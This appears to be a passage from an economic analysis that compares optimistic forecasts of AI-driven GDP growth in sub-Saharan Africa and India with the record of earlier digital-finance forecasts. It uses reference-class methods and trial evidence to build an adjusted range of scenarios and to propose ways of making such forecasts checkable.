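Adoption is the easiest assumption to check. In the IMF's most optimistic scenario for sub-Saharan Africa, adoption rises to about 40 percent within ten years. Microsoft estimates that 10.1 percent of people in Nigeria use AI. At the pace of the nine months to March 2026, Nigeria would need about 16 years to reach 40 percent. It could take less time, because the use of a new technology often speeds up once enough people have it. It could also take longer, because the IMF scenario concerns AI's share of work, not the share of people who use it.

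The gain per user is harder to compare because the task-based forecasts assume a cost saving, while the trials mostly measured other outcomes. In the Nairobi clinics, the median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, so the clinics saved no labour. The clinicians' gain in a task-based forecast would be close to zero, even though their decisions improved. GDP would also exclude most of the improvement, because a clinic that charges the same fee for a better diagnosis adds the same amount to output.

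The only money saving in the clinics was about 11 cents per patient, after paying for the model. McKinsey's lower estimate of AI's gains in African health care and pharmaceuticals is $1.9 billion a year. To reach it through this saving alone, clinics would need about 17 billion AI-assisted visits a year, more than 11 for every African. Reaching the African Development Bank's forecast of $70 billion for health would take more than 400 visits per person. Both forecasts cover many other uses of AI, such as drug research and hospital administration, so the trial doesn't refute them. But nearly all of the forecast gain would have to come from effects that the trial didn't find or didn't measure.

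These forecasts give no separate figure for the profits of very small firms, so the results for Kenyan business owners can't be compared with them. The average effect in that trial is consistent with either no gain or a modest one. The results for the Nigerian students can't be compared with the forecasts either, because most of the students will have worked for only a few years by 2035, when the largest forecasts end. Even a lasting gain in their English would barely affect GDP by then.

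## How should the record of digital forecasts change trust in AI forecasts?

Reference-class forecasting starts from how similar forecasts turned out, then adjusts for what is different about the new case. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps in which the forecaster chooses a class of comparable past projects, works out the spread of their results, and places the new project within that spread. This moves the original estimate toward the class average and widens its margin of error.

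Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's expert on curriculum projects how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, but he had not consulted this record when making his own estimate. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

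### Which past forecasts are similar enough?

The reference class has to be large enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. Flyvbjerg concedes that this is harder with an unfamiliar technology. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), choosing the class takes "both art and science", and finding projects with valid data is the hardest part.

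The ten digital claims compared earlier are a poor reference class by these standards, because only one has an independent measure of how much of the claimed gain was realized, and most are estimates of potential gains. Other classes a forecaster could use give very different answers. The table applies five of them to a forecast gain of 4 percent.

| Reference class | Result as a share of the forecast | A 4% gain becomes |
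|---|---|---|
| Grain saved in Jharkhand, averaged over a year | 40% | 1.6% |
| Rise in account ownership in low- and middle-income economies | 57% | 2.3% |
| First-year passengers on new railways | 66% | 2.6% |
| Returns on 1,015 older World Bank projects | 73% | 2.9% |
| Returns on more recent World Bank road projects | 106% | 4.2% |

Depending on the class chosen, the forecast either keeps its full value or loses more than half of it, and none of these classes measures GDP. A forecaster learns more by adjusting each factor separately, because the digital record has few totals but many measurements of adoption and of the gain per user.

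Some shortfalls are only delays. A country that reaches 40 percent AI adoption in 2040 instead of 2035 loses five years of gains but still gets the later ones. *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* questions whether errors in construction costs and first-year demand can show that a project wasn't worth building.

### Reasons to apply a similar discount

NITI Aayog's estimate that AI adoption could add $500 billion to $600 billion to India's GDP by 2035 is much like the 2016 estimate for digital finance. McKinsey supplied the adoption model, and the data firm IHS supplied baseline figures for both. The model covers about 850 occupations and 2,100 work activities, and estimates when AI could take over each activity. It then assumes that workers freed by AI will stay in the same sector and produce as much as before, or at most 20 percent less.

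Suppose banks employ 100 people and AI takes over the work of 20. If the saved time turns into new output, the banks' output rises by 16 to 20 percent. But if customers want only 5 percent more banking, output rises by 5 percent, and most of the freed workers need jobs elsewhere. Among the claims about digital infrastructure, the claim that saved time becomes new output had the worst record, and the estimate of 16 to 20 percent relies on the same assumption.

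AI forecasts also repeat the assumption of wide adoption. The African Development Bank's headline estimate of $1 trillion depends on countries across the continent becoming ready for AI, and the bank acknowledges that the gain would be smaller if only eight or ten did.

AI also needs much of what digital finance needed. Schindler and colleagues report that 78 percent of firms in sub-Saharan Africa have regular power cuts, which cost them 8.4 percent of annual sales on average. Only 38 percent of Africans used the internet in 2024. A shortage of phones helped hold back mobile money in northern Uganda.

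Some of the gain from AI may go abroad. If a Ghanaian firm saves $100 in labour and pays a foreign AI provider $30, Ghana gains at most $70. Schindler and colleagues warn that dominant platforms could take large profits. M-PESA's profits counted toward Kenya's GDP, but a payment for an imported service doesn't count toward the GDP of the buyer's country.

### Reasons for a smaller discount, or an upward correction

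AI improves while it spreads, whereas a mobile money transfer works much the same in a service's tenth year as in its first. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which people with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it. Each year of progress in the leading models cut the time per task by 8 percent. At that rate, the share of task time that AI saves would grow from 45 percent to about 64 percent in five years.

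The paper estimates a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years, around 30 times Acemoglu's estimate, using the five-year figure because it is the midpoint of the decade. It assumes that automation stays profitable because running the models costs very little compared with professional wages. That is reasonable, but a profitable tool can still spread slowly, as digital payments did in Mexico.

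The cost of using AI is also falling. Schindler and colleagues point to open models such as China's DeepSeek R1, which perform nearly as well as the best models at a fraction of the price. African developers already use them. This competition would also reduce the share of the gain that goes to foreign suppliers.

Mobile money needed thousands of agents holding cash, whereas AI can run on existing networks. Schindler and colleagues cite research finding that undersea internet cables raised employment by 4 to 10 percent in the connected parts of Africa, and AI services can use the same cables.

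AI can reach even farmers without smartphones. Schindler and colleagues describe a study of an AI advice service that worked by text message. Over one season, its users had 16.6 percent higher yields and 23 percent higher farm income than a matched comparison group. Farmers weren't randomly assigned to the service, so the gap may partly reflect more motivated farmers signing up.

A broader objection is that digital finance is the wrong comparison because AI could speed up productivity growth by automating research, which payment systems and digital IDs could not do. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) argues that estimates of AI-driven growth are generally too low because they rely on historical data that treat AI as ordinary information technology. The paper's own model includes this faster productivity growth, though the effect weakens as productivity rises.

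### What AI can do, and what it adds to output

Forecasts of AI's capabilities and forecasts of its economic effects have different track records, so they need different corrections. The clearest attempt to separate them is a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 forecasters with proven records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast US economic growth under each.

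The slow scenario now looks too pessimistic, at least for software. It assumes that AI in 2030 can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, but the best models can already finish many jobs of that length or longer, four years early. The economists had given the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Programming alone can't show which scenario is happening, because the scenarios also cover robots and creative work, but it suggests that forecasts of capability should be revised upward.

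Even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the median economist expected US growth of only 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5 percent in their overall forecast. The economists were very unsure, giving a range from 1 to 7 percent. AI professionals expected 5.3 percent. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

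The survey is a weak guide to poor countries, which have more catching up to do and face more obstacles. Only a small share of the experts contacted took part, and AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed. But the survey's distinction between what AI can do and its economic effect matches the digital record. UPI worked as its designers intended and spread very fast, yet output did not measurably rise faster in the Indian states that used it most.

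The digital record is therefore most useful for judging how quickly people and firms will take up AI and how much of the time they save will become output, because both still depend on phones, schools, power lines and employers. It is little help in judging what AI will be able to do in 2035.

### An adjusted forecast for sub-Saharan Africa

The IMF's high scenario for sub-Saharan Africa, a 4 percent gain in GDP over ten years, is the easiest AI forecast to adjust. Treating the region as one sector gives roughly the same total as the IMF's own calculation:

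52% of work exposed × 40% adoption × 10% cost saving ≈ 2.1% higher productivity

2.1% × 1.9 for extra investment ≈ 4.0% higher GDP

The adjustment below replaces each assumption with a range. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

The low value for exposure, 23 percent, is roughly the share of jobs that AI can affect today. The high value, 52 percent, is implied by the IMF scenario, in which AI also reaches farms and other sectors. The middle value is 35 percent.

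**Adoption.** In the IMF scenario, AI adoption rises by 31 points, from about 9 to 40 percent. The 2016 calculation also assumed a large rise, in account ownership. Pakistan achieved 18 percent of its assumed rise, Nigeria 41 percent and India 95 percent. Applying those shares to the 31 points gives adoption of 15, 22 and 38 percent. Schindler and colleagues' own comparison with electricity, the internet and mobile phones puts AI adoption at 16 percent on a slow path and 30 percent on a fast one, so the high value of 38 percent is generous.

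**Cost saving.** The low value is 5 percent, half of the scenario's figure, because the Nairobi clinics saved no time and the Kenyan business owners had no detectable average gain. The middle value, 14 percent, is Acemoglu's figure for tasks done with the AI of 2023. The high value, about 36 percent, comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Saving 64 percent of the time on a task cuts its total cost by that much when labour is 57 percent of the cost.

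**Extra investment.** The mobile money studies didn't find that households consistently invested more, so the low case assumes no extra investment. The middle case multiplies the productivity gain by 1.5, which corresponds to a one-third capital share. The high case keeps the IMF's multiplier of 1.9.

| | IMF high scenario | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 52% | 23% | 35% | 52% |
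| Adoption | 40% | 15% | 22% | 38% |
| Cost saving | 10% | 5% | 14% | 36% |
| Productivity gain | 2.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| Multiplier for extra investment | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| GDP gain after ten years | 4.0% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 13.5% |

The middle result is 40 percent of the IMF's high scenario, but four times its estimate for current conditions. The high result, 13.5 percent, is more than three times the IMF's high scenario. It requires every factor to reach the top of its range, which is the kind of assumption that went wrong in the digital forecasts. However, several high values could well occur together, because a better model can do more kinds of work, saves more on each task and attracts more users. The gain could also exceed 13.5 percent, because the formula leaves out faster research and the automation of whole industries.

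The next table starts from the middle result of 1.6 percent and changes one factor at a time.

| Factor changed | GDP gain at its low value | GDP gain at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Adoption | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Cost saving | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| Extra investment | 1.1% | 2.0% |

The saving on each task matters most to the forecast, because the measured effect ranges from no saving in a Nairobi clinic to very large gains among consultants. Trials that measure time and costs in ordinary African firms and farms would therefore narrow the forecast more than further surveys of who uses AI. Adoption matters second most. The adoption range counts how many people use AI, so if they used it for only half of the work it could help with, every result would be half as large.

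### What would make an AI forecast checkable?

Most of the digital claims were hard to check because their publishers left out information that later readers needed. Readers can check a forecast if it gives the baseline, dated adoption figures, a probability, a named outcome and the costs to people who are left out, and if someone plans the evaluation before the programme starts. The table shows what such a forecast might look like for an invented service that sends farmers AI advice by text message.

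| Element | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Average farm income is $900 in 2026, and likely to be $960 in 2030 without the service |
| Dated adoption | 20% of maize farmers act on at least one message a season by 2030 |
| Probability | Even odds of passing 20%, and a one-in-ten chance of passing 35% |
| Named outcome | Farm income in the national household survey is 2% higher in districts with the service |
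| Costs to those left out | The evaluators report the income of farmers without phones separately |
| Planned evaluation | A lottery decides which districts start in 2027 and which wait until 2031 |

A probability is worth publishing even if one result can't prove it wrong, because many forecasts can be checked together. If a ministry publishes 20 forecasts, each with a range that it expects to contain the result 80 percent of the time, about 16 results should fall inside. If only eight do, its ranges are too narrow. Nobody can score a consultancy this way if it publishes one large figure a decade with no range.

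The survey by Karger and colleagues comes closest to this standard. It uses historical baselines, named statistics, dates in 2030 and 2050, probabilities for each scenario and rules for settling each question. Forecasting each scenario separately also solves part of the problem with estimates of potential gains. If AI progress is rapid and growth stays at 2.5 percent, the economists' forecast for that scenario was too high, and an unmet condition can't explain the error. But the scenarios describe what AI can do and give no dated figures for adoption, and the survey covers only the United States.

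Among the forecasts for developing countries, the IMF's has the clearest baseline and assumptions, but it gives no probability for its high scenario. The African Development Bank's plan has many dated targets. Work is due to begin on two regional computing centres by the end of December 2026, and a fund is due to raise its first $4 billion by the same date. The bank expects AI adoption by small firms and public services to rise by 30 percentage points between 2028 and 2032. Progress on these targets can show whether the plan is on schedule, but not whether AI is raising output. The bank also gives no probabilities for its scenarios, so readers can't calculate an expected gain without assuming their own. For example, if the full $1 trillion gain had a one-in-five chance and the $250 billion "drift" scenario had a four-in-five chance, the expected gain would be $400 billion.

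Governments have made some forecasters use past results. In 2003 the UK Treasury told officials to adjust estimates of costs, benefits and duration for optimism, using data from earlier projects. The Department for Transport adopted reference-class forecasting for large projects the next year, as Flyvbjerg describes. Development banks and ministries could also require AI forecasters to use past results, starting with forecasts of adoption, for which they have the most data.

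Flyvbjerg and Bester also want governments to reward forecasters whose estimates prove accurate, as Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) explains. They also call for penalties and independent audits, according to ENR's *Study*. A finance ministry could create such incentives by holding back part of a consultancy's fee until the first adoption figures arrive. Waiting for the GDP result would take ten years and still not show how much of the growth came from AI.

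Evaluation therefore has to be part of the plan. Schindler and colleagues recommend short pilots of AI in schools, clinics and farming, with measurable goals and monitoring. If governments chose the pilot sites by lottery, the pilots would also provide the comparison groups that most digital programmes lacked.
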